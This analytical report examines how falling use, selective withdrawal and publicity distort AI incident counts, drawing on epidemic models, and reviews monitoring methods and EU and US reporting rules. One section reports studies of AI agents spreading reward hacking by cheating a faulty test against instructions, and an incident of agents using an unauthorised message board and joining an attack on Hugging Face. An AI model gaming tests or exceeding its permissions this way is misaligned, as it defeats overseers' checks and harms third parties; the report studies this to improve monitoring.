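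Researchers can tell that falling exposure is hiding a failure rate only if they measure exposure separately, and for most AI systems they can't. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that people had given eight projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They assumed that a star loses half its value every 24 months. If a scandal had led people to abandon deepfake software, this measure would have barely changed, because people can stop using a program without removing their star.

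### If people react at once

A simple model, made for this report with invented numbers, illustrates how much a public reaction could hide. It uses the response formula of Weitz and colleagues with k = 1 but leaves out contagion.

H is the number of harms in a month, f is the failure rate and E0 is normal use. Hc is the number of monthly harms at which people halve their use. Actual use is then E0/(1 + H/Hc), and harms are the failure rate times actual use:

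**H = fE0 / (1 + H/Hc)**

Suppose the system would cause 100 harms a month at normal use (fE0 = 100), and people halve their use when harms reach 50 a month. The solution is H = 50, because half the normal use causes half as many harms. If the failure rate doubles, H rises to 78 rather than doubling to 100, because people cut their use further.

| Failure rate | Harms at normal use | Harms after people react | Use, compared with normal |
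|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Doubled | 200 | 78 | 39% |
| Four times | 400 | 119 | 30% |
| Ten times | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

A tenfold rise in the failure rate therefore looks like a fourfold rise. But the count always moves in the right direction. To see why, multiply both sides of the equation by 1 + H/Hc:

**H × (1 + H/Hc) = fE0**

The left side increases with H. If f rises and E0 stays the same, the right side increases, so H must increase too. Harms cannot fall below their old level, because people would then use the system more than before, and more use at a higher failure rate would produce more harm.

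This argument applies to any immediate response in which more harm never leads to more use. Such a response can shrink an increase in harms but cannot reverse it. The more sharply people react, the smaller the increase can be. With k = 1, doubling the failure rate raises harms by at least 41%. With k = 4, the increase can be as small as 15%. An analyst could easily miss a 15% increase, since a count of 50 independent harms varies by about 14% from month to month by chance alone.

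### What people react to

The proof assumes that people react to the amount of harm, but studies of the 2009 flu give conflicting evidence on whether they do. *Skip the Trip* (Fenichel, Kuminoff and Chowell, 2013) analysed 1.7 million flight records to see when passengers missed flights they had already paid for. Missed flights rose with concern about swine flu, as measured by Google searches, but not with reported cases. The searches followed media attention closely and cases poorly. Concern accounted for only 0.34% of missed flights, though the study could not count people who never booked.

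*Measured voluntary avoidance behaviour during the 2009 A/H1N1 epidemic* found the reverse. Americans spent about 2.4 more minutes a day at home for every 1,000 confirmed cases, or about 22 more minutes a day at the peak, and media attention had no clear effect. People may rely on the news when deciding whether to fly and on case numbers when deciding whether to go out for the evening, but neither study tests this.

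If people react to publicity instead of harm, the count can fall while the failure rate rises, as in the example at the start of this report. The same can happen if people react to the failure rate, perhaps because a regulator publishes it. If the rate doubles and use falls by 60%, harms fall by 20%. In the model, people react to harm, so a fall in harm would bring them back. The count is therefore more likely to move in the opposite direction from the failure rate after a single notorious case than during a steady run of minor failures.

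### If people react late

News takes time to spread, so suppose people base this month's use on last month's harms. In the first month, nobody has reacted yet. Normal use in the table is one million a month, and the failure rate is one harm per 10,000 uses.

| Month | Uses | Harms | Harms per 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 333,000 | 33 | 1 |
| 3 | 600,000 | 60 | 1 |
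| 4 | 455,000 | 45 | 1 |
| 5 | 524,000 | 52 | 1 |
| Eventually | 500,000 | 50 | 1 |

Harms fall by two thirds in the second month although the system has not changed. If the company had released a safety update that month, observers would probably credit it for the drop. An analyst who divided harms by actual use would find the same failure rate every month.

Suppose the failure rate doubles after harms have settled at 50. Harms jump to 100, drop to 67 the next month, and eventually settle at 78. The drop from 100 to 67 could look like the end of the problem, but harms never return to 50.

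Harms can go lower if people respond more sharply. If k = 2, harms go from 50 to 100 and then to 40, which is below their old level even though the system is now twice as dangerous. They rise to 122 the following month, and the swings grow until harms alternate between about 13 and 187. Real counts would swing less regularly, since people don't all hear the news or change their habits on the same day. But a late, sharp reaction can briefly make a more dangerous system produce fewer harms than before, which an immediate reaction cannot.

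People may also return to AI systems more slowly than they leave. Someone who cancels a subscription after a bad story may not notice when the stories stop. In Mohammed and Alsammani's epidemic model, a slow return can produce repeated waves. For AI systems, it would keep the incident count low for longer and make the apparent improvement more convincing.

### Reporting and growth

If the failure rate is constant, the recorded count falls only if the drop in exposure outweighs any rise in the reported share. But reporting also affects use, because people can react only to harms they hear about. Suppose a system would cause 500 harms a month at normal use, 20% of harms reach the record, and people halve their use when 50 harms a month are *recorded*. The table shows what happens if either the failure rate or the reported share doubles.

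| | At first | Failure rate doubles | Reported share doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported share | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Recorded harms | 50 | 78 | 78 |
| Use, compared with normal | 50% | 39% | 39% |
| Harms that occur | 250 | 390 | 195 |

The last two columns have the same count and level of use, but actual harm rises by 56% in one and falls by 22% in the other. The fall occurs where reporting improves, which raises the count but also frightens more people away, so fewer are harmed. Dividing recorded harms by use gives double the original figure in both columns, so the correction that worked for late reactions fails here. It recovers the failure rate only if the share of harms that gets reported is stable.

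Growth in use can hide a drop caused by public reaction. On Trout and colleagues' index, use of general-purpose AI models grew by about 13% a month. At that pace, a product that lost 40% of its use overnight would be back at its old level in about four months.

Slower growth in use can also mask a failure rate, even if use never falls. Suppose bad publicity slows a product's growth from 13% a month to 5%. After a year, its use has risen by 80%, while use of similar products has more than quadrupled. If its failure rate and the share of failures reported stay the same, its incident count also rises by 80%. An analyst who had no usage figures for that product and assumed it had grown like the others would conclude that its failure rate had dropped by almost 60%.

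### When the people who leave are different

In the model so far, all users face the same risk. Suppose instead that a tenth of users are high-risk and face ten harms per 10,000 people a month, while the rest face one.

| | Everyone stays | Half the low-risk users leave | Half the high-risk users leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk users | 900,000 | 450,000 | 900,000 |
| High-risk users | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
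| Harms per month | 190 | 145 (−24%) | 140 (−26%) |
| Harms per 10,000 users | 1.90 | 2.64 (+39%) | 1.47 (−22%) |

The system is the same in both cases and the count falls by about a quarter in each, but the average failure rate rises in one case and falls in the other. An analyst with perfect records of harms and users would still misjudge the system without knowing which users had left.

Kremer (1996), in *Integrating Behavioral Choice into Epidemiological Models of AIDS*, argued that a higher risk of HIV infection gives people with little sexual activity a reason to cut back. Very active people may become fatalistic and cut back only slightly, or even become more active. When low-risk people withdraw in this way, the remaining pool of partners is riskier on average.

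Medical researchers more often worry about vulnerable people stopping a treatment, which they call "depletion of susceptibles". *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which women already taking hormone therapy seemed to have a lower risk of heart disease than other women. A later randomised trial found that starting the therapy raised the risk. When other researchers reanalysed the first study's data, comparing women who started the therapy with women who didn't, they found a similar increase. The original comparison had missed many of the women most prone to harm, because they were less likely to be among the long-term users. *Hormonal contraception and mental health* warns of the same problem with contraceptives, because women whose mood suffers tend to stop taking them, so looking only at current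 users can understate the harm.

A chatbot whose most vulnerable users have left could look safe for the same reason. In the last column of the table, the remaining users suffer 1.47 harms per 10,000. A new group with the original mix of people would suffer 1.90, or 29% more.

Selective withdrawal doesn't always mislead. *Point*, part of a debate among epidemiologists, notes that the hormone studies that were wrong about heart attacks were roughly right about blood clots, strokes and breast cancer. The relative risk of a heart attack reversed over time, so data from long-term users gave the wrong impression. The risk of clots also peaked early but then stayed high, so it was still visible among long-term users. By analogy, the bias should be worst for AI harms that mostly occur soon after people start using a system.

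Character.AI's ban on minors suggests how large this effect could be. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general cited more than 21.6 million American accounts, and Rijo reports that 2.1 million, about a tenth, had a stated age under 18. Nobody has measured how much more risk minors face. If they faced ten times the adult risk and all of them left, use would fall by 10% and harm by 53%. The average failure rate would almost halve, although the chatbots would be no safer for any remaining user.

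For most chatbots, it isn't clear whether low-risk or high-risk users would leave first. Casual users give up little by leaving, which suggests that the low-risk group would. But parents may keep the users most at risk away, much as visits to the Los Angeles Zoo fell most among children and older people on smog days.

### Why most AI failures are not like infections

When someone avoids catching a virus, they also protect everyone they would have infected. If each case infects three people, one case leads to 243 new cases in the fifth round of infection. If people halve their contacts, each case infects 1.5 people and the fifth round has about eight new cases, a drop of 97%. Most AI failures don't multiply like this. If people halve their use of a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, the harms also halve, but the reduction doesn't grow over time, because one person's decision to stop asking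 about symptoms doesn't protect the next person who asks.

Mohammed and Alsammani split the benefit of awareness in an epidemic into two parts. Healthy people withdraw and avoid infection, and infected people withdraw and stop infecting others. For a failure that isn't contagious, only withdrawal by potential victims reduces harm.

A flat incident count is much weaker evidence than a flat epidemic curve that awareness of harm has changed people's behaviour. An epidemic that levels off far from herd immunity needs an explanation, such as changed behaviour, but the count of non-contagious AI failures stays level whenever use, the failure rate and the reported share are steady. Herd immunity also can't end the harm from these failures, and if people return to using the system, harm rises only in proportion to use.

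Many AI failures can still happen at once. A faulty update might reach every user on the same day and cause a cluster of incidents that looks like a contagious outbreak. It would be more like food poisoning from a single kitchen, where customers fall ill together but don't infect each other, so someone who avoids the kitchen protects only themselves.

### AI failures that do spread

Some failures spread between AI agents that share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did when they saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

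Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three rounds, the share of agents cheating reached 30% when honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

This evidence comes from one kind of task, and all the networks used the same model. Susceptibility varies a lot between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

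In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) adapt epidemic models to this kind of spread. In the simplest version, R0 is the number of other agents that receive a misbehaving agent's work before something stops it, multiplied by the chance that each one adopts the behaviour. If R0 is below 1, one original failure leads on average to 1 + R0 + R0² + … failures in total, including itself, which adds up to 1/(1 − R0). For N agents, of which a share s misbehave without any prompting:

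**total failures = sN / (1 − R0)**

In this invented example, 1% of agents misbehave unprompted.

| | Agents | Others reached | Chance of copying | R0 | Total failures | Failures per 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,000 | 4 | 20% | 0.8 | 50 | 50 |
| Users shut down half the teams | 500 | 4 | 20% | 0.8 | 25 | 50 |
| Users halve every team | 500 | 2 | 20% | 0.4 | 8 | 17 |
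| Agents copy more readily | 1,000 | 4 | 24% | 0.96 | 250 | 250 |

Shutting down half the teams halves the failures, just as halving the use of an ordinary chatbot would. Halving the size of every team cuts failures by 83%, because each failure also reaches fewer agents. The failure rate per agent falls by two thirds, even though the agents are just as likely to misbehave unprompted or copy what they see. Dividing failures by use therefore doesn't show how safe the agents are, and masking can be much stronger than for failures that don't spread. If users later rebuilt the large teams, failures would grow proportionally more than the number of agents.

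The last row shows the opposite danger. A small rise in copying from 20% to 24% multiplies failures by five. The formula somewhat overstates failures at this level because an agent that is already misbehaving can't be recruited again. Once R0 passes 1, the formula no longer applies, and a single failure can spread through much of the system.

Nobody has good estimates of R0 for agents in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues tested four models on 20 scenarios. The models carried out the harmful action in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but when given a history in which another agent had already begun the action, they completed it in 40% to 95% of cases. These rates measure how readily agents continue bad behaviour, but not how often they would encounter it or pass it on.

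A real incident in July 2026 involved far more agents. Wu and colleagues cite an independent investigation that found roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents using an unauthorised message board and about 700 taking part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The agents exchanged information on the board, which is consistent with contagion. But Wu and colleagues note that nobody has established how the agents first found the board, and some may have discovered it independently.

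Bad news about a system usually makes people use it less, if it changes their behaviour at all. Agents, however, may learn how to fail from a shared record of failures, which would raise the failure rate itself. In one of Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, even though a reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats. A warning can lower the rate. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, the number of agents that cheated fell from 54 to 18 out of 84.

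An incident count can also miss the spread entirely, since an attack by 700 agents could add just one entry to the AI Incident Database, the same as an attack by one agent.

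## Ways to monitor failures when use is changing

An incident count is misleading when exposure, the failure rate and the share of failures reported change together, so analysts need to measure at least some of them separately. Five methods can help, but none measures all three.

| Method | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing use alongside incidents | Exposure | Changes in reporting and in who the users are |
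| Grading a random sample of conversations | Failure rate among current users | Rare failures |
| Repeating the same tests | Failure rate on fixed inputs | Failures the tests don't cover |
| Following a fixed panel of users | How each person's exposure changes | Rare harms and new users |
| Surveying people about harm | Harms that occur, and so the reported share | Rare harms and harms people don't notice |

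### Publishing use

California's mileage reports for driverless cars are the clearest current example of published data on use. Other companies could publish something similar without revealing their total use, because a trend needs only relative figures. If the incident count falls from 20 to 15 and a company reports that use fell from 100 to 60 on an index, recorded incidents per unit of use have risen by 25% (0.75 ÷ 0.6).

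One figure for total use may not be enough. If people stop asking a chatbot about symptoms but keep using it for homework, total conversations barely change, so the company would have to sort conversations by topic to detect the shift. Regulators would also have to define what counts as a conversation, or a company could lower its apparent failure rate by counting every greeting as one.

Hospitals could track how much AI is used by keeping better records. Santoro suggests that electronic health records should flag each diagnosis or treatment recommendation that involved AI, which most don't do today. He also wants the figures broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. This would help analysts notice if AI use fell more for some patients or types of care than for others, though a rate of harm alone would not show whether AI caused it.

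### Grading real conversations

Graders can estimate the failure rate by reading a random sample of conversations and dividing the number of bad replies by the size of the sample. No victim has to report anything, so stimulated reporting can't distort the result. A company can publish statistics about private conversations without publishing the conversations, as OpenAI did in 2025 with its figures on users who show signs of suicidal planning, but outsiders can't check the statistics.

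This method requires a lot of reading when failures are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no failures. Estimating the rate to within about 20% would take around a million conversations, or more than 8,000 hours of reading at 30 seconds each. Software can select suspicious conversations for people to read, but then the estimate depends on how many failures the software misses.

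The other problem is that logging user data raises privacy concerns, even when companies replace names with pseudonyms or combine the data (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). People who learn that strangers may read their conversations might also stop confiding in the chatbot, in which case the monitoring itself would reduce exposure.

A sample describes only the people who still use the system, but analysts can correct for selective withdrawal if they know each group's failure rate. In the earlier example, the average rose from 1.90 to 2.64 harms per 10,000 when half the low-risk users left. Weighting the two groups' rates by the original mix of users (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10) returns the average to 1.90, as it should, because the system did not change.

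### Repeating the same tests

Testing a system on the same inputs every month removes the effect of changing use, because the analyst decides what to ask and how often. Any change in the score then comes from the system or from chance. The legal-citation experiment by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson worked this way and revealed differences between ChatGPT models that nobody could have learned from the register of court decisions.

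This method doesn't require access to private conversations. Most of the work is in checking the answers, which in that experiment meant looking up more than 8,000 citations. The inputs may also become unrepresentative as people find new uses for a system, and a company could train its model to pass a test it has seen. Testers can keep the inputs secret and replace a few at a time, so that each version of the test overlaps with the last. They also need to test the product people use, because its search tools and safeguards can make it behave differently from the underlying model.

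### Panels and surveys

A panel follows the same people over time, including those who stop using a system. A television panel in Mexico City showed day by day how people's behaviour changed during the flu closures. For AI, the closest example is the 2025 diary study by Beacock, Xu and colleagues, but it was small and left out people who had already quit. To measure an awareness response, researchers would need to recruit a panel before a scandal and keep following people who stop using the system.

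Panels are better at measuring exposure than harm. If one person in 10,000 suffers a harm each month, a panel of 10,000 will record about one case a month, too few to show a trend. Tracking people's phones or conversations in detail also intrudes on their privacy, and those who object most may leave the panel.

Surveys can reveal harms that never reach an incident database. Criminologists use them to estimate how much crime people don't report to the police. If a survey implied that AI systems had harmed 10,000 people in a year and a database had recorded 100 of those cases, it would have captured 1% of them. Pew's 2026 survey on chatbots and loneliness shows that pollsters can ask the public about such harms, but the question described earlier measures opinion rather than harm.

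Mistaken survey answers are a serious problem when harm is rare. Suppose a system has harmed 0.1% of 5,000 respondents, and 1% of the others wrongly say it harmed them. About 55 people will say yes, but only five of them will be right. If the true number of victims doubles to ten, the number who say yes rises only to about 60. Publicity can also affect the answers, since news of a harm may help people recognise their own experience or lead them to blame AI for something else. Some victims, such as rejected job applicants, may not know that software was involved.

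### Correcting the count with a statistical model

Public incident databases use none of these methods. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that internal monitoring had detected 24 of the incidents (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits exposed the rest. The database probably misses many problems that companies find and fix privately, so the true share detected internally is likely higher. But the public count depends on outsiders noticing failures, and publicity can change how often they do.

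Abraham and colleagues tried to correct for this in their study of deepfakes. They took 296 incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering the 103 months from March 2017 to September 2025. They used GitHub stars to estimate exposure, as described earlier, and worldwide Google searches for "deepfake" to measure publicity. Their model predicts the number of incidents in each month:

**expected incidents = exposure × e^(a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃ × searches)**

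Here t is time, and the researchers estimated the b terms from the data. They used a negative binomial model, which allows counts to vary more from month to month than they would if events were independent. They also raised the counts for the latest months, by up to five times, to account for incidents not yet in the database.

A rise of one standard deviation in searches, about 24 points on a scale from 0 to 100, was associated with 88% more incidents, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.121). The researchers then compared the actual count with the model's prediction and looked for lasting shifts in the gap. They found one in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and the gap stayed high for the remaining 43 months.

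That shift persisted under other settings, such as a different rate at which a GitHub star loses its value. But every version relied on stars and Google searches, so these checks can't show whether stars track the use of deepfake software. The prediction also includes the two time terms, so if deepfake tools had become steadily more dangerous, the prediction could have included that increase as part of the normal trend, leaving little sign of it in the gap.

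The results for 2025 depend heavily on how exposure is measured. From February to September, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest level in the study. But in a more detailed version of the analysis, the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average because the number of stars had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk per use had really fallen.

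### Why the researchers still wanted experts

Abraham and colleagues concluded that models of this kind are inadequate without expert judgement. Their main evidence is that a similar analysis of news-based entries on driverless cars barely agreed with California's official collision record. There is no official record for deepfakes, so nobody can run the same check on them.

The researchers also had to make an important decision when using the deepfake model. One set of rules classified the period since March 2022 as "mitigated", meaning that something was keeping the harm in check, while another classified it as "unmitigated". The researchers chose "unmitigated" because no outside intervention had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level. An expert can also tell a regulator whether any company could withdraw the product, which can't be learned from a model of counts. But expert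 judgement can fail too, and in the driverless-car study it relied on the doubtful assumption that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous.

### How adjusting for publicity can hide a failure

Publicity is hard to adjust for because it can lower use, increase reporting, and itself result from more failures. In a hypothetical example, a system becomes twice as dangerous, and the resulting harms make the news.

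| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in the month | 10,000,000 | 6,000,000 |
| Harms per 100,000 uses | 1 | 2 |
| Harms that occur | 100 | 120 |
| Reported share | 20% | 30% |
| Recorded harms | 20 | 36 |
| Google searches | Low | High |

Suppose the analyst has no figures for use and sees this pattern over many months. The count is 80% higher whenever searches are high, so the analyst uses the model to estimate that publicity raises the count by 80%. With that effect removed, the adjusted count is 20 both before and after. The adjustment has removed the doubling of the failure rate along with the change in reporting.

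Accurate figures for use solve part of the problem. With only six million uses, the old failure rate and reported share would have produced 12 recorded harms. The actual count was 36, three times as many, but the analyst still can't tell how much of the difference comes from more failures and how much from better reporting. Repeating a test on the same inputs could separate the two. If the system now fails twice as often, the remaining factor of 1.5 is probably due to reporting.

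Publicity unrelated to failures could also help show how use and reporting affect incident counts. The ChatGPT boycott followed a Pentagon contract rather than a change in the chatbot, so any change in recorded failures that week would probably reflect use or reporting. But people may not learn to recognise a harmful reply from a political story, so it could affect reporting less than a story about a chatbot's victim would.

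### What the rules require in December 2026

Most of the new reporting rules cover incidents but not exposure.

| Rule | What companies report | Exposure | Who sees the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Draft form asks for users affected, not total users | Regulators |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Serious incidents involving the most advanced models | Not one of the code's four incident duties | Regulators |
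| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Not on the list of required contents | State officials |
| US crash-reporting order | Crashes involving automated vehicles | No mileage | The public, with some details withheld |

Article 72 of the AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to monitor them after release. Article 73 requires the companies to report serious incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

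In July 2026 the European Union postponed many of its rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The postponement does not mention Articles 72 and 73, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable. But the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, so perhaps few companies have to report anything yet.

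The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft reporting form, has a field for the "estimated number of users affected". This would help a regulator distinguish a fault that harmed one person from one that harmed thousands. But the form has no field for the total number of users, which a regulator would need to calculate a failure rate. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system for harmful patterns. The reports would serve that purpose better if they included the total number of users.

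The Commission can still ask for this in the guidance and template it must publish by 2 September 2027 for the monitoring plans that Article 72 requires. These plans are part of a system's technical documentation, which companies prepare for regulators rather than the public.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary because companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Its safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, companies that sign up to the chapter must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents, and take corrective action. These duties don't include publishing how much people use the model.

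California's SB 53 covers a narrow set of events, such as a loss of control over an advanced model that causes death or injury. A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally, according to the law's text on Counsel Stack. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though officials may share them with the legislature and other agencies.

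New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, which would exclude most of the failures discussed here, including invented citations and most bad replies about self-harm. Neither state's count could therefore show whether ordinary users were facing more or fewer failures. Adding the states' counts to the EU's would not help, because California's SB 53 includes some dangerous deception by a model before it has harmed anyone, whereas the EU's AI Act mostly counts harm that has already happened.

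The federal crash-reporting order gives the public more information but doesn't require companies to report mileage, so Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate the miles driven. California's mileage rules for driverless cars fill this gap within the state.

### The case against wider duties

A company with a few thousand users might pay almost as much to set up a reporting system as one with millions. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly to give companies more time and reduce their administrative burden. Regulators could limit the cost of reporting by requiring usage figures only for widely used products. Many companies must already count conversations or requests to bill customers and run their servers, but sorting them by topic would be extra work.

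Competitors can also use usage figures to see which products are growing. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that SB 53 directs agencies to consider trade secrets before they share incident reports. An index published a few months late would reveal less than current totals, and companies already publish user numbers when the numbers are flattering. A company could instead give the figures to a regulator in confidence, but then the public could not check a claim that its product had become safer.

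Sampling conversations threatens privacy more than publishing totals does. A monthly count of conversations about health identifies nobody if the group is large, but a grader who reads one of those conversations may learn who wrote it. Regulators could therefore begin with usage totals and repeated tests, and require samples only where the possible harm is serious enough to justify the intrusion.

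Companies that look hard for failures may also appear more dangerous than those that don't. Abraham and colleagues propose legal protection for companies that report problems, including near misses. This could encourage honesty, but overly broad protection could make it harder for victims to hold a company responsible. Independent audits would give companies another reason not to ignore failures.

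When the EU's postponed reporting rules take effect, the number of known incidents may jump because companies have started reporting them, even if AI systems fail no more often than before. Regulators could keep the old news-based count alongside the new one for a year or two, so that analysts can estimate how much of any jump comes from the new rules.
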